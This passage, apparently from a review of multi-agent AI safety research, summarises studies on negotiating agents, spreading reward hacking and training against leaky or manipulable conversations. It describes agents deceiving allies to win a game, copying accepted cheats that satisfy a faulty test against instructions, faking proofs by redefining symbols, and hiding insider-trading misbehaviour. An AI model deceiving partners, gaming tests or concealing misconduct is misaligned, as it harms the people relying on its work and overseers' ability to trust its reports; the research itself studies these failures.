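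Forty people played 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models only, drawn from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast.

| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
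| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People bargained harder than the models, made simpler deals and rarely promised troops. The 73.5% rate of closing deals given for people in the paper's introduction doesn't match its results. According to the abstract, people were significantly less reliable than the models, but the difference is statistically clear only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also won about as often as people did while giving away far more, so the comparison alone does not show that being accommodating causes losses.

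Changing one agent's instructions while keeping its opponents the same gives better evidence. When O'Neill and colleagues told the agent to push for deals in its own favour, its win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. It still closed 95.1% of its negotiations, so the other models rarely walked away from the tougher bargainer. This resembles the bargaining games, where a stubborn player gains if a flexible partner gives way.

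Telling the agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%. The share of its negotiations that contained a deceptive message, as judged from its private reasoning, rose from 21.1% to 83.0%. In one game, a player hid its conflicting objective from an ally and persuaded that ally to attack another of its allies. After the first ally betrayed it, the player pretended to forgive the ally, accepted more troops and used them to win.

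Models can therefore profit by misleading other models, though we cannot tell from a win rate which lies the opponents believed. Win rate is also a bad measure of safe behaviour, since the most deceptive agent scored highest among the modified agents. An agent barred from negotiating won only 12.3% of games, so avoiding negotiation did not solve the problem.

### Cheating that spreads without a hostile partner

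A teammate can also lead an agent astray without meaning to influence it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent had to fail the test or report it, so obeying the rule conflicted with maximizing the task score.

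Most of the 17 experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which was marked as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Even in the first round, when the record was empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

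In most of the other experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat and varied what agents saw. A single accepted cheat made cheating much more common in three models. The rate for gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58% and gpt-5.6-luna, which already cheated 44% of the time, reached 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

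Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission, or because it shows them a method that works. Both probably contribute. Agents were much more likely to copy the same cheat when it was labelled as accepted, which supports the first explanation. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated, which fits the second.

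The cheater's example influenced other agents, but a message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference. An attacker could presumably exploit this by getting one bad solution accepted into a shared record. Warnings from honest teammates had more influence than the cheater's message. In one experiment with unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after reading one.

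In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not continue on the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were meant to prove theorems. One made a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones.

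Influence is harder to measure in such cases. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents probably found a message board of exploits only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's planted cheats avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw them.

Groups can also make deception worse. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated insider-trading task misbehaved more and hid it more when they interacted with other agents than when they decided alone. General honesty training reduced this, even though it did not include the trading task.

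### Training against a self-interested opponent

Agents can also be trained to withstand changes in their partner's behaviour. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) takes this approach, and its tests include a language-model task. The agents worked reliably with unfamiliar partners and were less prone to free-riding. Those partners shared the agents' goals, though, so the results cover unreliable teammates but not hostile partners.

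Huang and colleagues trained language models for conversations in which the other side's interests conflict with the user's. The opponent seeks an advantage for itself and has no interest in wrecking the conversation, much like the rational adversaries in adversarial diversity training. Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent replies to the opponent, for example in a negotiation over rent.
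2. The opponent, which sees only the conversation, writes down any private facts about the user that it can infer.
3. A judge compares these with the user's real secrets to get a leakage score $L$, and rates the agent's progress on its task as $U$. Both run from 0 to 1.
4. The agent receives the reward $U-0.5L$.

Subtracting leakage from progress keeps the agent from going silent, since a reply that reveals nothing and achieves nothing earns 0. The weight of 0.5 on leakage is fairly lenient, because a reply that completes the task and reveals every secret earns 0.5, more than the 0.33 for a discreet reply that makes a little progress.

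In the main experiments, the agents trained against Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was not updated during training. They also practised making decisions from material that mixed sound evidence with manipulative claims. The table gives results before and after training, in per cent.

| Model | Task progress | Leakage | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52 → 60 | 58 → 19 | 54 → 66 |
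| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 → 63 | 37 → 6 | 59 → 71 |
| Marin-8B | 51 → 62 | 57 → 13 | 52 → 80 |

For comparison, GPT-5.5 leaked 19% and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11% without this training. Reporting progress and leakage separately matters because an agent can improve one by neglecting the other. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on stories instead, its reward for these conversations rose but its task progress fell, probably because its replies became less informative. In a check of sampled replies, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training, so the trained agents did not protect secrets by lying more.

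The researchers also tested two of the agents with Claude Haiku 4.5, an opponent whose interests conflicted with the agents' and which the agents had not met in training. Most of the protection carried over, with Qwen3-4B keeping 86.5% of its reduction in leakage and Llama-3.1-8B keeping 82.5%.

Protection against manipulation is less well tested. The misleading material was fixed in advance, so no opponent could change its story when the agent resisted. For Qwen3-4B, a prompt about loyalty led to correct decisions 73% of the time, compared with 66% for the training. The leakage tests have a similar gap because Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the successful attackers in Go, had not trained against the finished agents it faced.
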